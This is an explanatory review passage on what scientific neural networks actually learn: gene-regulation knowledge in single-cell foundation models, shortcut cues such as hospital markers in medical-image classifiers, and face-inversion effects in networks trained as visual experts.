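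Evo 2 generated DNA with a chosen pattern of open regions, which proteins can reach, and laboratory experiments confirmed the pattern. However, other predictive models guided the generation, so the result doesn't show how much Evo 2 itself had learned about gene regulation. Without extra training, Evo 2 can also predict which mutations are harmful, including some outside the protein-coding parts of genes. It could do this by learning which DNA letters evolution has preserved, without representing what they do.

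### What the cell models read

A nerve cell and a liver cell have nearly the same DNA but use different genes. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, and single-cell sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in each cell.

Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, describe how the two most studied cell models process these counts. Geneformer receives a list of a cell's genes, ranked by relative activity, and is trained to recover genes that have been hidden or changed. scGPT receives each gene's name with its activity, sorted into one of 50 levels, and is trained to predict hidden levels. Each network was trained on roughly 30 million human cells.

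To do this well, a network has to learn which genes tend to be active together. To learn regulation, it would also have to learn which genes affect which others. For example, if a transcription factor activates a gene, reducing the factor should reduce the gene's activity, but reducing the gene's activity need not affect the factor.

### Three genes and the direction of control

An invented example shows why the training data may not be enough. Suppose the activities of genes A, B and C each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the first cell type, A controls both of the others:

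$$B = 0.8A + 0.6\,e_B,\qquad C = 0.8A + 0.6\,e_C$$

where $e_B$ and $e_C$ are independent random noise with a normal distribution. In the second, B controls A and A controls C:

$$A = 0.8B + 0.6\,e_A,\qquad C = 0.8A + 0.6\,e_C$$

The third is the same as the second with B and C swapped. In all three, A has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other genes, and B and C have a correlation of 0.64. Because the activities follow a normal distribution, these correlations determine every other pattern in the data. If training hides C, the best prediction in all three is 0.8A, and knowing B doesn't help. A larger network or more cells would make no difference.

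An experiment can tell the three apart. Suppose researchers force A down to −2:

| Who controls whom | Average B afterwards | Average C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A controls B and C | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| B controls A, and A controls C | 0 | −1.6 |
| C controls A, and A controls B | −1.6 | 0 |

Data from undisturbed cells can sometimes show the direction of control. If B and C each controlled A independently, B and C would be uncorrelated, which would rule out all three arrangements in the table. Measurements over time can also help. But a network trained only to fill in missing genes has no general way to distinguish a gene that controls another from one that merely varies with it.

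### An atlas of Geneformer's features

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on all 18 layers of a large version of Geneformer, using 2,000 cells from the human leukaemia cell line K562. Each layer's dictionary had room for 4,608 features, and all but 419 across the 18 layers were active at least once, giving an atlas of 82,525 features. This total therefore mostly reflects the size of the dictionaries, not the number of separate biological concepts.

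For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped with a known group of genes more than chance would predict. The groups came from five databases and included genes that work in the same process and genes whose proteins interact. Of the features, 52.4% matched at least one group. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to genes that cells use when they divide. In scGPT, 31.0% of 24,527 features had a match. The test is looser than the one for protein features, which also required a feature to cover enough of the labelled cases.

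Geneformer seems to use many of these features. Kendiukhov switched off 50 annotated features, one at a time, in a middle layer. For the median feature, this changed the network's predictions for genes in the feature's own group 2.36 times as much as its predictions for other genes.

Kendiukhov used knockdown experiments, in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time, to separate genes that vary together from genes that control one another. If Geneformer has features for the genes that a transcription factor controls, knocking down that factor should mainly change those features. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. But the features that changed matched a transcription factor's known targets for only three of the 48 factors tested.

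Training the autoencoders on cells from more tissues raised the number of factors that passed to five, none of them among the original three. This suggests that chance played a large part in which factors passed. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the autoencoders.

The test could have missed some regulatory knowledge because it used only 20 cells per knockdown, an average of 2.5 features changed, and the database of known targets is far from complete. A positive result would not have proved much about direction either. Knocking down a factor changes the activity of its targets, and that change is already present in the input, so a feature that only groups those targets could respond.

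### Attention and simple gene statistics

Geneformer might instead store regulatory links in its attention, where researchers found contacts between amino acids in protein models. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used the strength of attention between two genes to predict which genes change after a knockdown. The score is the chance that a method ranks a gene that changed above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

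| Information used | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the second gene varies between cells | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In K562 cells, attention was no better than a correlation calculated from a single dataset. It was clearly better in retinal RPE1 cells, and worse in an experiment that increased gene activity instead of reducing it.

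The important comparison is with the last row, which ranks genes by their variance. This ranking is the same whichever gene the researchers knocked down. It works because some genes change easily, whatever the disturbance, so a method can score well on this test without any information about regulation.

Kendiukhov tested whether attention added any information beyond the simple statistics for each gene. A model combining those statistics scored 0.895 on K562 cells, and adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. Disabling the 50 attention heads that best matched known regulatory links also had no significant effect on the predictions. These results are strong evidence against attention being a map of gene regulation, although the network could hold regulatory information elsewhere.

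### Predicting experiments

A more direct test is to have the models predict the result of an experiment. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested scGPT, Geneformer and five other deep learning models. The first test used data from K562 cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

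The simplest competitor added the two separate effects:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{\text{control}}$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of each gene's activity. If activating A doubles a gene's activity and activating B quadruples it, the formula predicts that activating both will multiply it by eight. The formula includes no interaction between A and B and uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did. For most genes, scGPT predicted the same activity whichever genes the researchers had activated.

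The second test used genes the models had never seen perturbed. None of the models tested consistently beat a method that always predicts the average result of the training experiments. *Systema* likewise found that simple averages did about as well as scGPT and two other methods across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple method that beat the leading deep learning models.

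In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' second test, a linear model first trained on perturbation experiments in another cell line consistently beat the other approaches. Pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit. This fits the three-gene example, since experiments contain information about cause that ordinary measurements may lack. But the linear model did better on genes that behaved similarly in the two cell lines, so it may mostly have carried over effects that researchers had already measured rather than learned general rules of regulation.

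### Cell types and natural variation

Simple methods also do well on tasks that don't require knowledge of regulation. Kedzierska and colleagues tested whether the models' activations group cells by type without further training. On five datasets, Geneformer and scGPT generally did worse than two established methods and simply using the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells. scGPT beat all of these on one dataset of blood cells. In pancreas data from five sources, Geneformer's representations grouped cells mainly by experiment, not by cell type.

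The models were also imperfect at the task they were trained on. When scGPT predicted hidden activity levels directly from the other genes, it did worse than always guessing the average. The median correlation between Geneformer's predicted gene rankings and the true ones was 0.56.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* compares 13 cell models with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. On a stomach dataset that the paper presents as representative, principal component analysis scored 0.65 for grouping cells by type, and only one model scored higher, at 0.68.

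A gene's measured activity differs between cells partly because the cells really differ and partly because sequencing captures only some of their RNA. Garg probed scGPT for a quantity that depends on both sources of variation. The baseline was the score achievable using only sequencing depth, a measure of how much RNA sequencing captured from each cell.

| Dataset | Floor | Probe score | Share recovered |
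|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 blood cells | 0.60 | 0.81 | 57% |
| About 20,000 blood cells | 0.13 | 0.57 | 52% |

The first score looks much better, but sequencing depth alone could account for most of it. Across four datasets, the probes scored 0.35 to 0.81 and recovered 28% to 57% of the range between floor and ceiling, so scGPT represents some of the real variation between cells. These percentages may be slightly too low, because Garg compressed scGPT's activations to 64 numbers before probing but did not compress the inputs used for the floor and ceiling.

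### Replies from the models' defenders

Some of the criticism may depend on the choice of cells. Three of the four datasets that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used came from K562, a cancer cell line. Geneformer's developers had left cancer cells out of its training data because their many mutations could be misleading. Ahlmann-Eltze's team acknowledges this limitation, but it doesn't apply to scGPT's failure on the RPE1 cells, which are not cancerous.

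Defenders also point out that developers designed these models for fine-tuning, whereas Kedzierska and colleagues tested them without it. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Christina Theodoris, who led the work on Geneformer, says it was useful both with and without fine-tuning. Geneformer helped her team identify a previously unknown transcription factor in heart muscle cells and possible treatment targets for a heart disease, and experiments in cells supported both findings. But a few confirmed predictions don't show how often the model is right or whether a simpler method would have found the same genes. A lack of fine-tuning can't explain the results on pairs of genes, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned scGPT and Geneformer.

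A small amount of labelled data is enough for some tasks. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, trained linear probes on scGPT's activations and identified broad types of blood and brain cells almost perfectly. They then traced each answer to the genes that contributed most. These genes included many of the markers biologists use to identify the cell types, far more than ranking genes by activity alone would have found.

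*Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) argues that cell models contain regulatory knowledge that applies across datasets, but that current methods are too simple to extract it. This is possible, since a probe's failure to find knowledge is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. But if researchers train a more powerful method on known regulatory links, they will need to show that the knowledge came from the cell model and not from those links.

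Whether the large models beat simple baselines also depends on the measure used. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that several recent benchmarks have found measures on which the large models do better, and describes the question as unsettled. Rezaei Jafari's team showed how this can happen using simulated cells with 128 genes and a known regulatory network. They trained a version of scGPT on unperturbed cells, then fine-tuned it, with an added prediction network, on simulated perturbations. The combined model scored 0.96 out of 1 for keeping the effects of different perturbations distinct. Yet its typical error across all genes was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for a method that always predicted the average perturbed cell.

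## Medical images: correct diagnoses from the wrong evidence

Geneformer grouped some cells by experiment rather than by type. Networks that read medical images can make a similar but more dangerous mistake. An image carries traces of the hospital, the scanner and the patient's treatment, which are often correlated with the disease, so a network can diagnose most test images correctly by relying on these traces instead of signs of the disease itself. Researchers have exposed such shortcuts by studying where the errors occur and by altering the images.

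### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for a network that guesses.

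| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from either NIH or Mount Sinai did worse on X-rays from the other hospital. On pooled X-rays from both, a network reached an AUC of 0.931, far above what it achieved on either hospital's images alone. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a network could raise its pooled score a lot by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

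To test whether the X-rays contained enough information to identify the hospital, the researchers trained another network to do so. It was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. They then divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 regions could each identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The strongest cues included a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but covering it would have left many other cues.

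The network could even distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency X-rays had inverted colours.

### Two hospitals with different disease rates

An invented example shows how much a network can gain from recognising the hospital. Two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays. Hospital A has 90 patients with pneumonia and hospital B has 10. A classifier ignores the lungs and scores every image from A above every image from B. Pairing each of the 100 X-rays that show pneumonia with each of the 1,900 that don't gives 190,000 pairs:

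- In 90 × 990 = 89,100 pairs, the pneumonia image is from A and the other is from B, so the classifier ranks them correctly.
- In 10 × 910 = 9,100 pairs, it is the other way round, and the classifier is wrong.
- In the other 91,800 pairs, both images are from the same hospital. These are ties, which count as half.

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{89{,}100+\tfrac12\times 91{,}800}{190{,}000}\approx 0.71$$

If each hospital has 50 cases instead, 47,500 pairs are right, 47,500 are wrong and the rest are ties, so the AUC is 0.50.

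A trained network would probably use the lungs as well. Suppose that signs in the lungs give an AUC of 0.74 at any hospital, and that one classifier uses them only to rank images from the same hospital, always putting A above B:

| Classifier uses | AUC with rates of 9% and 1% | AUC with rates of 5% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Lungs only | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Hospital first, then lungs | 0.83 | 0.62 |

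The last classifier looks best when the rates differ, but it is worse than the lungs-only classifier when they are equal.

Zech and colleagues ran a real version of this test. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% but different rates at the two hospitals:

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
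|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence that the pneumonia detectors were identifying the hospital than the hospital-recognition test, which showed only that a network could do so. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

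In the first experiment, the network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, at 0.815, though the uncertainty is large. Pooling the data was therefore not necessarily harmful, but the 0.931 figure was misleading because it would have led a hospital to expect much better performance than it would get.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that these relied mostly on shortcuts. All 408 positive images came from a collection taken from scientific papers and websites, and all 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

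On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. It also did not help to count Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows added to the images, and the image edges. Next, the team trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

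The researchers then edited X-rays to test whether the networks relied on the features these methods had suggested. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted towards the diagnosis associated with each marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

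Testing at new hospitals can miss shortcuts. The difference in positioning, for example, also existed in the Spanish data. Networks can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if men test positive more often at both hospitals, this cue will raise the score at both. DeGrave and his colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

Performance can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that the AUC of a COVID-19 classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second, mostly later set of patients from the same institution.

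### Recorded race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category rather than a biological one. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the dataset they had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on other datasets. Nobody has been able to identify the cue they used, unlike the metal marker, which doctors can see once someone points it out.

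The team tested many explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body size together gave 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of machine could still predict race. In most cases, one ninth of the image was nearly as good as the whole. Networks even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. However, training on data with an equal distribution of diseases clearly lowered the AUC, to 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the diagnostic labels suggest, or the balanced data may have been harder to learn from.

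The cue is a domain regularity because it holds across hospitals. A network trained to predict recorded race is supposed to use it. The cue becomes a shortcut if a network uses it to diagnose a disease that is merely more common, or more often recorded, in one group. Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether diagnostic networks do this, although earlier studies had found that such networks were less accurate for some racial groups.

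The cue may also come from several indirect sources. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound videos could predict age and sex at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. These predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn to predict race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

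### Skin-lesion classifiers and dermatologists

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues made the closest comparison between medical networks and specialists, comparing the cues they use rather than their accuracy. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. The five included two smartphone apps, Scanoma and SSCD, and DeepDerm, a reproduction of a network that its developers said performed at the level of dermatologists.

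For each classifier, the researchers trained generative networks to turn a photograph into two similar versions, one that the classifier would call benign and another it would call malignant. They designed the training so that the two versions would differ only in ways that affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of images without knowing which version was which. In each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Some photographs were ordinary clinical ones, and others were taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin.

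| Cue | Use by dermatologists | Use by the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Suggests melanoma | The same, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images |
| Several colours in the lesion | Suggests melanoma | Usually the same |
| Irregular network of pigment | Suggests melanoma | The same for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Suggests melanoma | The same for some, most clearly the competition-style classifier |
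| Pink tint across the image | No established use | Benign for some, malignant for others |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | No established use | Usually benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | No established use | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Not in diagnostic guidelines | Benign for some, malignant for others |
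| Darker surrounding skin | No established use | Malignant in clinical images |

The classifiers therefore shared several of the dermatologists' main cues within the lesion, but also used the surrounding skin and the lighting. Some of these extra cues may carry real information. Brown spots, for example, can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. The pink tint is harder to defend because it can depend on the camera. To check its effect, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images. Pinker images led DeepDerm to give more benign predictions and Scanoma more malignant ones, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested.

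The effect of darker surrounding skin could lead to more false alarms for patients with dark skin. It was most common in the competition-style classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. However, the generative networks could not separate skin tone from lighting, so it is uncertain which of the two caused the effect.

Using the same cues as an expert did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. All five classifiers did poorly on a set of images that none had trained on. Some errors also resembled those an expert might make. Scanoma called one benign lesion malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have had it biopsied. Another false alarm was partly due to the lack of grooves in the surrounding skin.

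The method can find only cues that dermatologists can notice and describe, so it would probably miss one like the race cue in X-rays. How often a cue appeared also doesn't measure how strongly it affected a classifier.

### Large pretrained networks

Newer systems often build on large networks pretrained on many medical images, but these can still use shortcuts. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six networks pretrained to match images with text. One task was to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain that is visible on an X-ray. Five networks did better when patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. The sixth performed close to chance across a range of diseases.

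The gap may depend on how researchers use the network. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at 17 depths of MedCLIP, one of the six. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without. Another team found AUCs of 0.940 and 0.770 for an older network trained directly on the same dataset. The MedCLIP probes' confidence was similar with and without drains until the 13th of 16 blocks and then diverged, which suggests the drain mainly affects the later layers.

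This evidence is weaker than evidence from an edited image, because patients with drains may differ in other ways. The drain labels were also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images that were labelled "no drain" or otherwise stood out, and found drains in three of those labelled "no drain".

Pretrained networks also encode where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear classifier using their activations was 86% accurate at identifying which of 15 manufacturers made the X-ray machine, and 47% accurate at identifying which of 37 institutions the image came from. As *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, this does not show that a diagnosis depends on that information.

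The evidence of such dependence is better in pathology, where networks examine images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that ten pretrained networks all strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), their errors came from confusing an image with similar ones from the same centre.

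### Reducing the shortcuts

More varied training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes a comparison of 20 pathology networks in which those with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Correcting for staining and centre differences did not eliminate the drop in performance at other centres.

Fine-tuning has produced larger improvements. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) developed a method at the company Waiv and applied it to ten networks. Before fine-tuning, one of them, Phikon-v2, grouped lymph-node images by which of five Dutch centres they came from. Afterwards, it grouped them by whether they contained cancer, although the fine-tuning data included none of those centres. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the match between its groups and the centres fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while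 the match with cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. Average scores on diagnostic and other slide-level tasks also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6. These results show that the activations became better organised, but not how much a diagnosis prone to shortcuts would improve at a new hospital.

Removing information about the hospital does not always improve diagnosis. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, pretrained a small network on unlabelled X-rays from two sources, which raised its AUC for pneumonia on a third dataset from 0.67 to 0.78. They then added a training penalty that applied if another classifier could identify the source. A probe's accuracy at identifying the source fell from 99% to 85%, but the average AUC for pneumonia fell to 0.72 and varied much more between runs.

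He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for linear probes when a cue is correlated with the diagnosis. Take chest drains and collapsed lungs. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those with a drain, and $\pi_0$ the share among those without. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average activations for patients with and without a collapsed lung. If drains make no difference to the average within either diagnosis, the overall averages with and without a drain still differ by

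$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

Standard methods of erasing the drain force this difference to zero. Since $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ differ, $m_1$ must then equal $m_0$, and no linear probe can detect the collapsed lung. Erasure can avoid this only by leaving some information about drains within each diagnosis. On real chest X-rays, standard erasure reduced diagnostic accuracy and still left drains detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues instead removed only the differences within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. They aimed to protect patients' privacy and did not test whether the method reduces shortcuts at new hospitals.

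Tests at new hospitals expose cues that are specific to one place, but they may not reveal that a network relies on chest drains, which look much the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues warned that such a network could do well at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. Testing for this shortcut requires X-rays taken before treatment, or edited images in which only the drain changes.

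## Faces and birds: networks trained as visual experts

Researchers studying medical images measured networks against human specialists to find where the networks fell short. Psychologists who study face recognition have instead used networks to test theories of human expertise. Nearly everyone is an expert at recognising faces. Since the 1980s, psychologists have argued about whether this skill depends on a mechanism that works only for faces or on one that a birdwatcher also uses for birds. Studies of people can't easily settle this, because nobody has as much experience with birds as with faces, but researchers can give networks equal experience with both.

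### Upside-down faces

Most things are harder to recognise upside down, but turning them over impairs recognition much more for faces than for objects. This is the face inversion effect. Suppose that turning photographs upside down lowers people's accuracy from 90% to 70% for faces and from 90% to 85% for chairs. Some of the 20-point drop for faces could come from seeing anything in an unusual position, so the inversion effect is the 15-point difference between the two drops. People show the effect when they identify individuals. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* (2025) reports that they also show it when they judge a face's emotion, gender or species.

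Many psychologists took the inversion effect as evidence that the brain has a mechanism just for faces. In 1986, Diamond and Carey challenged this by reporting that dog experts had as much trouble with upside-down dogs as with upside-down faces. All faces have the same basic layout, eyes above nose above mouth, so Diamond and Carey suggested that people tell them apart by small differences in the distances between features, which are hard to judge upside down. Dogs also share a basic layout, and an expert learns to distinguish them in the same way. On this account, faces are special only because most people have never practised as much on anything else.

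Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues defend a general version of this idea, the expertise hypothesis. They propose that people use one mechanism to distinguish similar members of any category they know well. Part of their evidence comes from the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds more strongly to faces than to objects. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies in which this region also responded to X-rays and to Greebles, invented figures that Gauthier's team trained people to recognise.

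There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Yovel, Grosbard and Abudarham (2023), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, note that most later studies of experts on cars, birds and other objects found smaller inversion effects for those objects than for faces. An exception is a 2018 study in which people who could recognise individual budgerigars showed as large an inversion effect for these birds as for faces. Experts may also pay more attention to the things they know about, which could increase activity in many brain areas, including the face area.

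These human studies don't separate several possible causes. Babies spend about a quarter of their waking time looking at faces, whereas even a lifelong dog breeder starts later. The kind of expertise also varies. The dog and budgerigar experts could recognise individuals, while most of the others could identify only a species or a model of car. Yovel and colleagues add that separate mechanisms for faces and dogs could produce inversion effects of the same size, although both sides assumed that equal effects would mean a shared mechanism.

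### Equal training on faces, birds and objects

Yovel and colleagues separated these causes by training networks on different categories. They first trained the convolutional network VGG-16 to recognise 500 kinds of inanimate object, then made four copies and fine-tuned every layer of each. The first copy learned to recognise 30 people, the second 30 individual birds, the third 30 bird species and the fourth 30 kinds of object. The networks for people, species and objects had 100 images per class. The researchers do not give the number for individual birds separately, but they describe all four networks as fully matched. They also trained networks on 260 people, species or kinds of object, but had too few individual birds to do the same with them.

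To test a network, the researchers gave it pairs of new photographs. Half of the pairs showed the same class, such as the same person, and half showed different classes. They compared the network's activations for the two photographs in its last layer before the output. If the network distinguishes the classes well, these activations should be more similar for matching pairs. The researchers measured this with the AUC, here the chance that a random matching pair has more similar activations than a random non-matching pair. They calculated it for 30 batches of 100 pairs, first upright and then upside down.

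They expressed the size of each inversion effect as Cohen's $d$, the average drop in score divided by a measure of how much the scores varied:

| Network trained and tested on | $d$ with 30 classes | $d$ with 260 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| Individual birds | 4.79 | Not tested |
| Bird species | 2.93 | 2.67 |
| Objects | 1.84 | 2.53 |

The drops for faces and individual birds were large and did not differ significantly. Those for species and objects were smaller, and the effect for objects in the 30-class network was not statistically significant. Each network showed an inversion effect only for the category it had been trained on. For example, turning faces upside down made no clear difference to the network trained on individual birds.

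Yovel and colleagues conclude that the size of the inversion effect depends on whether a network has to distinguish individuals, not on how much experience it has. Individuals look more alike than species or kinds of object, so a network must specialise in finer details to tell them apart. These details help with the upright images it learned from but not with upside-down ones. Specialising in any category could therefore produce an inversion effect, even if the categories share no mechanism.

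Comparing the network trained on individual birds with the one trained on species is especially informative because both learned about birds. But their photographs came from different datasets, so differences in the birds' poses or backgrounds may also have contributed to the results. The object network also had an advantage because its classes came from the 500 that the original network had already learned.

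No network learned to recognise both faces and individual birds, so none had the opportunity to develop a mechanism for both. The finding that each effect occurred in only one network therefore counts less strongly against a general mechanism. Yovel and colleagues cite an earlier network that learned faces and objects together and developed separate groups of units for them. That network identified individual people but only kinds of object, so it doesn't show whether two skills that both involve recognising individuals would also use separate units.

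### Why the effect sizes look so large

A $d$ of 7.34 is enormous by the standards of psychology. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues cite human inversion effects of 0.24, 0.31 and 0.37 from one study. The gap between these figures doesn't mean that turning faces upside down affects the network 20 or 30 times as much as it affects people.

The definition of $d$ explains the difference:

$$d=\frac{\text{average upright score}-\text{average inverted score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

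In a study of people, the standard deviation includes differences between participants, some of whom recognise faces much better than others. Yovel and colleagues tested one network 30 times with different batches of photographs, so the results varied only because of which pairs were in each batch, and averaging over 100 pairs removes much of that variation.

Suppose a network's average score falls from 0.95 for upright faces to 0.80 for inverted ones, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between batches. Then $d$ is 0.15 / 0.03, or 5. If each batch contained four times as many pairs, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.015 and $d$ would rise to about 10, although the network would be no worse at recognising inverted faces.

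Even comparisons between the four networks need care. The $d$ for faces was about 1.5 times the $d$ for individual birds, but the drops in AUC did not differ significantly. The larger $d$ for faces may partly reflect scores that varied less between batches. The thirty batches also don't measure how much the results would vary between networks trained from different random starts.

### Whether a face expert has a head start

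*CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis* (Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs, 2023) reports that networks trained to sort objects into general categories were a better starting point for learning fine distinctions than networks trained to recognise faces. If people use the same mechanism to recognise faces and birds, one might instead expect a network that is already good with faces to learn birds easily. Yovel and colleagues describe related results, in which researchers had to retrain more layers of a face network than of an object network to reach similar accuracy.

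This suggests that the features that distinguish one face from another are too specialised to help much with birds or cars. If the same is true in the brain, a car enthusiast would learn to tell cars apart better by using general object recognition than by using the face system. The result makes the expertise hypothesis less plausible if the brain is efficient, but it can't show which system the brain uses. Defenders of the hypothesis could also object to the comparison with a face-only network. They think the fusiform face area specialises in fine distinctions of many kinds, and a network trained only on faces is a poor model of such a region.

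An object network may be a better starting point partly because it has learned from a wider range of things. Zhao and colleagues tested how well object networks could learn to identify 1,000 people. Those trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, reached an average accuracy of 34%, while those trained on a smaller and less varied collection reached 20%.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition*, looked for several well-known features of human face perception, including the inversion effect, a characteristic pattern of similarity between faces, and lower accuracy for faces of less familiar races. Networks trained to identify people showed all of them, while networks trained on objects did not.

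The researchers also trained networks to recognise objects and to detect whether a face was present, using as many faces as the identification networks had seen. These networks did not show the characteristics either. To develop them, networks therefore had to learn to tell faces apart, not just see many of them.

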